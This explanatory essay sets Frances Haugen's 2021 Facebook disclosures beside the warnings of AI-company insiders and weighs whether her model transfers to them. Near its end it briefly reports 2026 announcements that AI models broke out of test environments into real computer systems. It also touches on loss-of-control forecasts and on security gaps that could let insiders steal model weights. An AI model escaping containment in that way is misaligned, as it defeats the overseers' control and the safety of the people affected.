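# Frances Haugen's Facebook disclosures as a model for AI lab whistleblowers

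## What Haugen disclosed in 2021 and how she did it

Frances Haugen is an American data scientist who worked as a product manager at Facebook, now Meta, from 2019 to May 2021. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the press and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors. *The Wall Street Journal* used them in the Facebook Files, a series of articles that began in September 2021.

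People who want employees of AI companies to speak up about dangers they see at work now cite Haugen as a precedent. One example is *Frances Haugen*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies. The argument that AI insiders should do as she did has three premises, all of which depend on exactly what she did: her disclosures worked, people inside AI companies can offer comparable evidence, and the law would protect them.

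A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, and whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. The same memo may therefore be protected if it goes to a regulator but not if it goes to a newspaper. *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*, a law review article on the case, explains that the applicable law depends on the complaint and on the protection the whistleblower wants. Haugen chose the SEC's whistleblower programme.

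### From Facebook's civic team to the Journal

Facebook recruited Haugen to a 200-person team that worked against election interference, according to *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company’s worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021). She told the Senate in her written evidence, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), that she took the job because someone close to her had become radicalised online. She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage.

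After the November 2020 election, Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the unit where this work was done, and spread its staff around the company. In the official transcript of her hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Haugen named this as the moment she realised the problems needed help from outside. She said that about six months later, all seven members of her group moved to other teams or quit within six weeks.

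Haugen photographed the documents one at a time, as she told Carole Cadwalladr in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (2026), and got at least half of them out in a couple of weeks. She did not have to break into anything, and any Facebook employee could open the research on teenagers.

Accounts differ on whether Haugen went first to a lawyer or to a reporter. AIWI says she began with a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid, the US nonprofit that represented her. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Top Democratic Operative Bill Burton Advising Facebook Whistleblower* reported in early October 2021 that she had been giving documents to a Journal reporter for ten months, which would put the start around December 2020. Martineau writes in *So You Wanna Be A Whistleblower?* that Haugen came to Whistleblower Aid shortly after Libby Liu became its chief executive in spring 2021. If both dates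 are right, Haugen took much of the risk of leaking before these lawyers represented her.

### What each channel supplied

The Journal made the evidence public while Haugen was still anonymous. Its reporter Jeff Horwitz also went through internal minutes with her and tried to work out what they meant.

Lawyers at Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints with the SEC on behalf of an "anonymous client" and helped Haugen plan the release of the documents. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC pay insiders whose original information leads to successful enforcement, and it forbids their employers to retaliate. Her lawyer John Tye said the act protected her from lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, though how far such protection would extend at an AI company is a separate question. Filing with the SEC brings little publicity, since the agency does not comment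 on whether it is investigating. The complaints became public because a congressional source gave them to CBS.

On 3 October Haugen gave up her anonymity on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. She said in the interview, transcribed in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, that Facebook had turned on safety systems before the 2020 election and switched many of them off afterwards. Facebook replied that some had stayed on. Her disclosures drew attention from both parties at a Senate hearing two days later. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, compared her documents to the files that exposed the tobacco industry and called on the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. John Thune, a Republican, promoted a bill that would, among other things, explore a federal whistleblowing programme for technology workers.

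Later in October, a consortium of almost 20 news outlets began publishing its own stories, working from copies with the names of users and junior employees redacted. Morris adds that five state attorneys general also had some of the documents. Haugen then took the material to the British and European parliaments and to both houses of the French parliament. The timing helped her because European lawmakers were finishing new rules for large platforms and could use the evidence immediately. On 1 December, back in Washington, she repeated her charges to a House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, 2021).

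### The complaints to the SEC

Each complaint alleged that Facebook had made a material misrepresentation, meaning a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. Haugen's lawyers compared Facebook's public statements with its internal documents and argued that investors would have cared about the differences. They did not ask the SEC to decide whether Facebook was bad for society, which is not its job. The table draws on the complaints as CBS News published them and as Just Security, a law and policy site, summarised them.

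| Subject | Facebook's public position | Internal record, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress he did not believe the platform harmed children | Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls |
| 2020 election and 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol | It removed language and accounts that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1% of violent speech |
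| Ethnic violence abroad | It was taking the right corrective actions after Myanmar | It lacked software to detect abuse in Hindi and Bengali |
| "XCheck" list of prominent accounts | The same rules applied to everyone | Staff reviewed under 10% of the listed accounts' content |
| Ranking by "meaningful social interactions" | The 2018 change put friends and family first | The change made outrage and misinformation likelier to spread |
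| Human trafficking | Its policies and technology prevented such abuse | Traffickers used its products at every stage, from recruitment to exploitation |
| Size of the user base | Duplicates made up roughly 5–10% of monthly users | Its advertising estimates ignored duplicates, and young people in rich countries were using Facebook less |
| Hate speech | It proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified | It removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech |

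Some of the gaps are clearer than others. The two percentages in the hate speech complaint have different denominators, so they could both be true, and any deception would have to lie in the impression left by the larger one. Just Security similarly notes that the figures are hard to compare. The complaint about user numbers is closer to ordinary securities law, as David Rosenfeld, a former SEC enforcement official, said in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach*. He also said that the agency traditionally would not look at harm to teenagers. But there was a partial precedent in 2019, when Facebook paid the SEC $100 million, without admitting wrongdoing, over its failure to disclose the misuse of user data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

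Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints, which became public in February 2022. One alleged that climate misinformation was prominent on Facebook and that the company had lacked a clear policy on it as recently as the previous year. The other alleged that executives had overstated their efforts against false claims about covid. Popovich (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*, notes that the legal theory behind the complaints was novel, though several other whistleblowers had tried it in the preceding years.

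### The complaint about children

The five-page complaint on harm to children is the best known of the ten and shows most clearly how the reasoning works.

At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people can benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg for the company's own research. Facebook sent back six pages that included none of its studies.

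The Journal obtained those studies through Haugen. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quotes a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a March 2020 presentation, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram worsened their mood at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. In another presentation, 13% of British teenagers and 6% of American teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it.

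The SEC complaint used the one-in-three figure and added that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury, and 17% said it worsened eating problems. It gave three reasons why investors would care. Parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some shareholders would refuse to own the stock on ethical grounds. Others would avoid it for fear that regulators would step in.

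Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, disputed the numbers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). She pointed out that the survey asked about Instagram's effect on a given problem only if people had already reported having that problem. "One in three" therefore meant one in three of the girls with body image issues. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt, including 51% to 13% for loneliness. The claim that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 people, all of whom already had difficulties of some kind. The figures on suicidal thoughts came from a larger survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, about 1% of whom said they had suicidal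 thoughts that they felt began on Instagram.

The samples were also small. In its notes to the *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook says that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the body image questions, so "one in three" means fewer than fifty girls. Facebook adds that the sample was not representative and that the study could not show cause and effect. It also calls the causal wording in the researchers' headline "myopic".

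Much of this is correct, and it applies to the SEC complaint too. By Raychoudhury's figures, 38% of girls who struggled with suicidal thoughts and self-harm said Instagram helped and 49% said it had no impact. The remaining share, about 13%, is almost certainly the complaint's 13.5%, which the complaint presents as a share of all teenage girls on Instagram rather than of girls already in distress. Outside researchers were also cautious. Michigan Public (2021) reported that large peer-reviewed studies of young people and media had found few correlations, and quoted Odgers, whose study of 2,100 participants was one of them, calling the evidence "mostly null".

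The reply is weaker against the charge of misleading investors, which requires proof only that the company knew of troubling findings and gave a rosier account, not that Instagram harms girls. Facebook published two sets of slides in late September, after the Journal had reported on them and weeks after refusing the senators. In making its point about sample size, Facebook also left out surveys from 2021 that, according to Wells and colleagues, covered tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of what they saw on Instagram. The most quoted percentages, however, came from earlier and smaller studies.

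Still, the weaker the research was, the easier it is to defend "quite small" as an honest reading of the evidence. Zuckerberg's remark about benefits was not strictly false either. The complaint makes a stronger case about what executives omitted than about what they said. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge later let investors pursue similar claims over Mosseri's statements.

### Her standing and her backers

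Facebook challenged Haugen's credibility as well as her evidence. Spokespeople said that she had worked there for less than two years, had not attended meetings where executives made decisions, and was testifying about subjects she had not worked on. Haugen had acknowledged the last point herself, telling Senator Ted Cruz, "I did not work directly on issues concerning children."

Most of what she alleged hardly depends on whether she witnessed it, because slides record what researchers found and notes of briefings with Zuckerberg record what he chose. She told senators that, according to such notes from April 2020, he declined to remove a ranking signal that staff linked to hate speech and misinformation, even in countries at risk of violence, if removing it would reduce the company's engagement measure.

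The documents contain less evidence about motive. When asked why Zuckerberg would make the decision recorded in the minutes, Haugen said that she and Horwitz had struggled to understand it and guessed that staff bonuses depended on the measure. She stressed that this was only their interpretation. She also could not tell Cruz whether Facebook had discussed how to respond to its findings on teenagers and suicide, or what was in the research she had not seen, though someone who had worked on child safety might have known.

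She also had more help than most whistleblowers get. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, citing Politico, reported that Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies, had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. His philanthropic organisation Luminate handled her press and government relations in Europe, and Bryson Gillette, the firm of former Obama spokesman Bill Burton, handled her publicity in the United States. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, Glenn Greenwald treats this support as grounds for suspicion, but he also quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that donors including Omidyar's groups paid the publicity firm, while Haugen lived on her own cryptocurrency wealth and took money from his groups only for travel and similar costs.

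Omidyar's money is relevant to how easily someone else could repeat what Haugen did, though not to the authenticity of the Facebook documents. A GoFundMe appeal, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, raised $67,114 from 1,071 donors, which would have covered little of the cost of a lawsuit against a company worth about a trillion dollars. Facebook called the documents stolen but never sued her.

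## What the disclosures changed and what they did not

The success of Haugen's disclosures can be judged by whether the public paid attention, authorities enforced the law against Facebook, legislators passed new laws, or the company changed its conduct. The disclosures plainly drew attention, and they prompted a state investigation that led, five years later, to a settlement of up to about $17 billion. Their effect on legislation and the company's conduct is smaller and harder to separate from other causes.

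### Public attention

The Journal's series caused the biggest reputational crisis in Facebook's history, according to Pascual (2026), who interviewed Haugen for *El País*. Within weeks the company renamed itself Meta. AIWI reports that some observers saw the scandal as one reason for the new name, and that an executive later told staff the rebranding had drawn more coverage than the Facebook Files.

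Interest in the disclosures lasted. Pascual writes that the documents helped parents "connect the dots" between social media and their children's eating disorders or suicides, and that thousands of families sued. Aaron Sorkin's film about the leak, *The Social Reckoning*, opened in cinemas in October 2026. Haugen told Cadwalladr that the film was "inspired by" her story and links her disclosures more closely to the attack on the Capitol than the real chronology did.

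Of the four effects, this is the easiest to credit to Haugen, because the public had not seen these documents before she copied them.

### From the Journal's reports to a settlement

Enforcement came mainly from the states. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general investigated Meta after newspapers, beginning with the Journal, reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In October 2023 a coalition of states sued the company in federal court, and nine other attorneys general sued in their own states.

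The coalition alleged that Meta had designed its apps to make children use them compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. It also alleged that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) forbids. The deception claim followed the same reasoning as Haugen's SEC complaints, but the states accused Meta of misleading consumers, so they did not have to explain why an investor would care about teenagers' mental health.

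Meta tried several times to stop the case. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed part of it but ruled that the alleged deception "fits readily" within state consumer protection law, according to her order on FindLaw. In June 2026 a court refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. In August a court dismissed an appeal based on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The California Attorney General (2026) announced the August ruling just before the trial.

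The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify. Meta denied liability. The judge approved the settlement within hours by entering a consent judgment, which makes the terms enforceable as a court order, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). Some announcements from that day call the settlement "proposed". After the judgment, Meta had six months to make the product changes, PPC Land (2026) reports.

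Most of the terms concern users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these:

- a default limit of two hours a day, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications overnight or during school hours, by default
- no counts of likes and no cosmetic surgery filters
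- the option of a feed that is not personalised
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also do more to detect underage users and give an independent auditor wide access to information. An injunction bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

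News reports give different numbers of states because they count different things. According to ComplexDiscovery, 33 states brought the federal case in 2023 and 29 took it to trial. All 29 pursued the child privacy claims, but only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried consumer protection claims at that stage, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 47 states, many of which were not in the trial, plus the District of Columbia and three territories, for a total of 51 attorneys general. Texas settled separately on the same day for about $1 billion, according to Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (2026).

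The other two states, Florida and New Mexico, did not join. According to Orlando Weekly, Florida's attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" and promised to go to trial. New Mexico had already won a jury verdict, and its attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the state had secured stronger protections in court, including a ban on romantic or sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors.

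### How much the settlement owes to Haugen

Meta's settlement is worth at most $17.1 billion, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement With Meta* (2026), though other published figures range from $16.7 billion to $17.2 billion. Only about $12 billion is guaranteed, which the Daily Journal reports as $1.2 billion a year for ten years. The rest, up to $500 million a year, depends on other large platforms adopting comparable measures, and the judge questioned whether they would. Even the maximum is about three months' profit for Meta, according to Jackson (2026) in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. Calvert (2026) writes that the four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion.

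Meta also avoided further disclosure. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, told Jackson that she welcomed many of the terms but would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when.

Haugen's role is clearest at the start. The Journal's stories gave the attorneys general a reason to investigate, and five of them had some of her documents by the end of 2021. The states then gathered evidence for years. Their trial witnesses included Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, who testified that the company put profit ahead of safety. The states also showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide, from a deck about regulation that he had co-written, that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Haugen left Facebook in 2021, so that slide cannot have come from her.

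Meta also had other reasons to settle. James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Smalley that the company was probably responding to mounting lawsuits, angry parents and recent defeats in New Mexico and Los Angeles. In the Los Angeles case, a jury had ordered Meta and YouTube to pay one plaintiff $6 million. Haugen's documents may well have encouraged some of these suits too, but by 2026 her leak was one of many causes of the settlement.

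### The complaints to the SEC

The SEC complaints have had much less visible effect. AIWI counts them among the outcomes of the case but reports no result for any of them. In the four years after Haugen filed the first complaints, the SEC announced no enforcement action against Meta based on them. Because the agency is silent about its investigations, the lack of an announcement does not prove that it ignored her.

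According to AIWI, the Federal Trade Commission tried to reopen a 2020 case against Meta and sought to ban the company from making money from children's data. But the largest known payment came from state officials applying consumer protection and child privacy law. An insider who imitated only Haugen's SEC filings would be relying on the part of her strategy with the weakest public record of results.

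### New laws in Europe, none in Congress

Haugen did not inspire the European Union's Digital Services Act or the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, though AIWI says that her disclosures "fed into" both. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published its draft bill in May 2021, the month Haugen left Facebook. Both drafts already required platforms to assess the risks their services created.

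Haugen could still have influenced the amendments to the EU's Digital Services Act. She gave evidence to members of the European Parliament in November 2021, two months before they voted on their version of the text. The Commission's draft told the largest platforms to consider their effects on the rights of children, among other risks. The final law, adopted in 2022, also names serious harm to physical and mental well-being, the subject of her best-known documents, and bans advertising to minors based on profiles of their personal data. But campaigners had been pressing for stricter rules before she went public, and it is hard to say which changes would have failed without her.

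In Britain, a parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill questioned Haugen in October 2021. The act that Parliament passed two years later requires the largest services to summarise the findings of their risk assessments for children, which would address her complaint that Facebook kept such findings to itself. But the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online, also put pressure on ministers. AIWI's phrase "fed into" is therefore fair, and a stronger claim would need evidence about particular clauses.

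The European law has since given regulators a way to act on the kind of harm Haugen described. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had not done enough about the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, according to the French child protection association e-Enfance (2026).

Congress has done less. Haugen backed the Kids Online Safety Act and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the second of which would open platforms' data to outside researchers. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Neither bill had become law when AIWI wrote its account, shortly before 2026. AIWI also credits Haugen with prompting debate about reforming Section 230. The states won their settlement without any of these changes, and their federal privacy claims relied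 on a 1998 law.

### What Meta did differently

Facebook made its quickest concession in late September 2021, when it paused work on a version of Instagram for younger children. This was about two weeks after the Journal's first stories and before Haugen testified. AIWI says the company reportedly delayed other products too. The link to the leak is strong here, though pausing an unreleased product is easier than changing one that billions of people use.

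Changes to the main apps took longer. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the settlement as a continuation of the company's work with parents and experts. It cites Teen Accounts, introduced in 2024, which give teenagers automatic protections and their parents more control. Ortutay notes that child safety experts and some former employees dismiss such features as window dressing. By 2024 Meta faced lawsuits from most states, so it is hard to credit Teen Accounts to a leak three years earlier. The terms of the 2026 settlement are easier to assess because a court can enforce them.

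Haugen said in 2022 that Meta had made few meaningful changes. She was harsher in June 2026, when the headline of her interview with Pascual quoted her as saying, "We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents." She expected the next big legal fight to be over the AI companions that children talk to. She gave the interview before the states settled, but the settlement would not necessarily change her mind, because its terms cover two apps and leave out many of her complaints, including those about ethnic violence abroad.

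Meta now faces large payments, an auditor and a court order, though it admitted no wrongdoing. Cadwalladr wrote six weeks after the settlement that "less than nothing" has happened since 2021 to hold the company to account, which is too strong.

### The effect on internal research

A leak can also make a company more careful about what it studies. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the dangers children faced in its virtual reality products. Whistleblower Aid, which had represented Haugen, also represented them.

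*The Washington Post* reported that, about six weeks after Haugen's leak became public, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment. According to the documents the newspaper described, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their communications. It also suggested that they describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Sattizahn said that a boss had ordered the deletion of a German teenager's statement that adults had propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

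Meta denied suppressing research. It said the allegations relied on a few selected documents and that it had never imposed a general ban on research with young people. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety. On the deleted account, it said privacy law requires companies to erase data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

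The number of approved studies does not show whether the leak had a chilling effect, because it excludes the proposals that lawyers turned down and does not reflect how researchers worded their results. But the 2023 slide about accepting fines suggests that staff were still writing down damaging things well after 2021, so any chilling effect was incomplete.

Anyone who wants to follow Haugen still faces a serious risk of having less evidence to disclose. Her case depended on Facebook paying researchers to ask teenagers uncomfortable questions and keeping the answers where any employee could read them. A company that expects leaks can restrict access to its studies, route them through lawyers or decline to run them, though it may then learn less about the harm it causes. Outside scrutiny can make up for some of this. The settlement's auditor does not have to wait for a leak, and Meta intends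 to share data with an independent research foundation, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

### What it cost Haugen

Facebook did not sue Haugen, though AIWI notes that other whistleblowers had faced lawsuits for breach of contract. It adds that some commentators thought suing her would only increase the backlash against the company. Her fame may therefore have protected her as much as the law did, and an insider with a less popular cause could not count on that protection.

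Haugen did not return to her old line of work. In 2022 she founded a nonprofit, Beyond the Screen, and attended the State of the Union address as President Biden's guest. She published a memoir in 2023 and has held research posts at universities in Australia and Canada. According to KQED's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen on Facebook's 'Social Reckoning'*, the memoir describes the personal and professional toll of going public.

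## How AI insiders have followed the case and departed from it

Critics had accused Facebook of doing harm long before 2021, and Haugen added proof from the company's own files. Other people had been "ringing the alarm bell for ten years," she said in Duke Today's *Facebook Whistleblower to Students* (2023), "but I was able to validate it."

Her remark separates two things an insider can offer, documents and warnings. Documents show what a company knew and when, and outsiders can check them without trusting the person who copied them. A warning is the insider's judgement about a future danger, so its weight depends on that person's expertise and honesty. The second premise of the argument for imitating Haugen is that people at AI companies can offer evidence comparable to hers, but since 2024 the best-known of them have mostly offered warnings.

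### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had resigned because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. In May he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company, even truthfully. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, refusing put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk. News outlets estimated the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million.

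On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Departing employees who signed could never criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI had apparently done this since 2017, and the secrecy clause helps explain why so few outsiders knew. A LessWrong post cited by AIWI estimates that more than 500 people may have signed.

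OpenAI gave way quickly. Piper later said that it contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back equity, but Vox then reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved the provision. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause and to release those who had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, though he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

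This episode resembles Haugen's disclosures more closely than any other here. A reporter compared OpenAI's written terms with its chief executive's account of them, and the company changed its practice within days. But the terms concerned employment contracts and contained no evidence about how dangerous OpenAI's technology was.

### The Right to Warn letter

After the Vox story, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo and represented him and his allies without charge. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind was a current employee. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

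The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction through the loss of control of autonomous AI. They argued that the companies knew far more about these dangers than the public did and had only weak obligations to tell governments. They asked the companies to commit themselves to four things:

- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity
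- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last request is the only one that covers what Haugen did, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information "unnecessarily", and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public. They held that employees should remain free to speak publicly until such a process existed.

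Haugen would have had trouble meeting the first condition. She took tens of thousands of pages on subjects from human trafficking to duplicate accounts, although a few slide decks would have sufficed to raise the alarm about teenagers. Her conduct is easier to reconcile with the condition about using an anonymous process, because it applies only where an adequate process exists. At a company without one, an employee could go to a newspaper first, as she may have done.

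The signatories also depended on the companies' consent, whereas Haugen relied on a federal statute and copied the files without asking. In their letter, they asked employers to promise not to punish such behaviour, and an employer can decline.

Some companies have made part of the promise. Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. AIWI says the policy's protections against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It also cites the AI Safety Index, which scores companies on whether they have said non-disparagement agreements cannot stop employees from reporting safety problems. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.

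### Saunders at the Senate

William Saunders, one of the signatories, came closest to using Haugen's forum. In September 2024 he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who had also chaired her hearing three years earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists three other witnesses at his hearing, including a former Google researcher.

Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, where he worked on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Much of his evidence was a forecast. He thought it plausible that in as little as three years a company could build AI able to do most economically valuable work, and said that nobody knew how to make it safe.

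Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, also describes problems that had already occurred at OpenAI. He says that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He adds that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities, and that the Superalignment team no longer existed after its leaders had struggled to get resources.

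Saunders's claim about OpenAI's security resembles Haugen's complaints to the SEC, since he contrasted the company's public assurances with what he had seen inside. He had firsthand knowledge of his subject, whereas Haugen had not worked on child safety. But the only appendix to his written testimony is the Right to Warn letter, so senators had one former engineer's word about OpenAI's security rather than internal documents they could quote, as they could with Facebook's slides.

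### Whether confidentiality explains the lack of detail

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, raised this problem on the day the letter appeared. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he wrote that readers hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. The only specific complaint he found in the accompanying *New York Times* article was Kokotajlo's account of a suspicion among some staff that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton also complained that people who sign such letters do not connect their fears to their companies' actual products and decisions, or explain what safe development would look like.

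He was not hostile to the signatories. He saw them as part of the same pattern as Haugen, in which a company hires idealists to make its products safer and then loses interest in their work. He also acknowledged their most likely defence, that they had signed agreements forbidding them to say more. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

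This defence is true but incomplete, because Haugen also had duties of confidentiality and risked a lawsuit by breaking them. Most of the signatories decided not to take that risk. Their decision was reasonable, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether they were holding back strong evidence. Saunders's testimony three months later suggests that at least one of them could have been more specific in June.

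There are better reasons why they could not simply copy her. Eight of the 13 had already left the companies, one of them in 2021, and could no longer open the files. Haugen collected hers while she still worked at Facebook. Some evidence about AI would also be dangerous to publish. A document describing the security holes that Saunders mentioned would have helped thieves, whereas nobody could do much harm with a survey of teenagers' feelings about Instagram. An insider could still give such a document to a regulator, if there was one with the authority and expertise to use it.

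### Evidence of a danger that has not happened

Facebook could dispute its own surveys even though teenagers had reported harm they had already suffered. No survey can record people losing control of AI before it happens, and a leaked memo with an estimated 10% chance of it would prove only that its author believed that estimate.

Such a memo would also reveal little, because people at AI companies, including executives, already say openly that they fear their own products. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. By contrast, Facebook's executives had played down the harm, so documents showing that they knew about it were news.

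Documents are more useful for showing what a company did about the danger. In April 2025, anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Test schedules and version records could confirm or refute those claims long before anyone came to harm. They could also support a charge like Haugen's, that a company had misled investors or customers. But most of the warnings are about whether a disaster is likely, and these records could not show that it was.

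The closest parallel to Haugen's documents so far also comes from Meta. In August 2025, journalists reported on an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's AI chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it, according to AIWI. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed. Insiders can therefore still obtain damning documents about AI. This one contained a rule Meta had already written down, so readers could see what was wrong with it without a forecast.

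### Coxon's resignation

The most widely read warning contained less evidence than Saunders's testimony. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views within days.

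Coxon does not appear to have disclosed any documents. Neither Newton nor the Associated Press report *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) mentions any. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*), but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He objected to the race itself, which both companies were running openly.

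He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. That makes his post harder to dismiss as marketing and is a reason to think he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

The post drew so much attention partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Newton notes that Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon, had been making similar warnings for years to a much smaller audience. The 2026 incidents gave Coxon some of the confirmation that Haugen's documents had given Facebook's critics in 2021.

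Within days Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon may have hastened those statements, but OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar warning shortly before he resigned. The statements are also a much weaker result than the court order Meta now faces.

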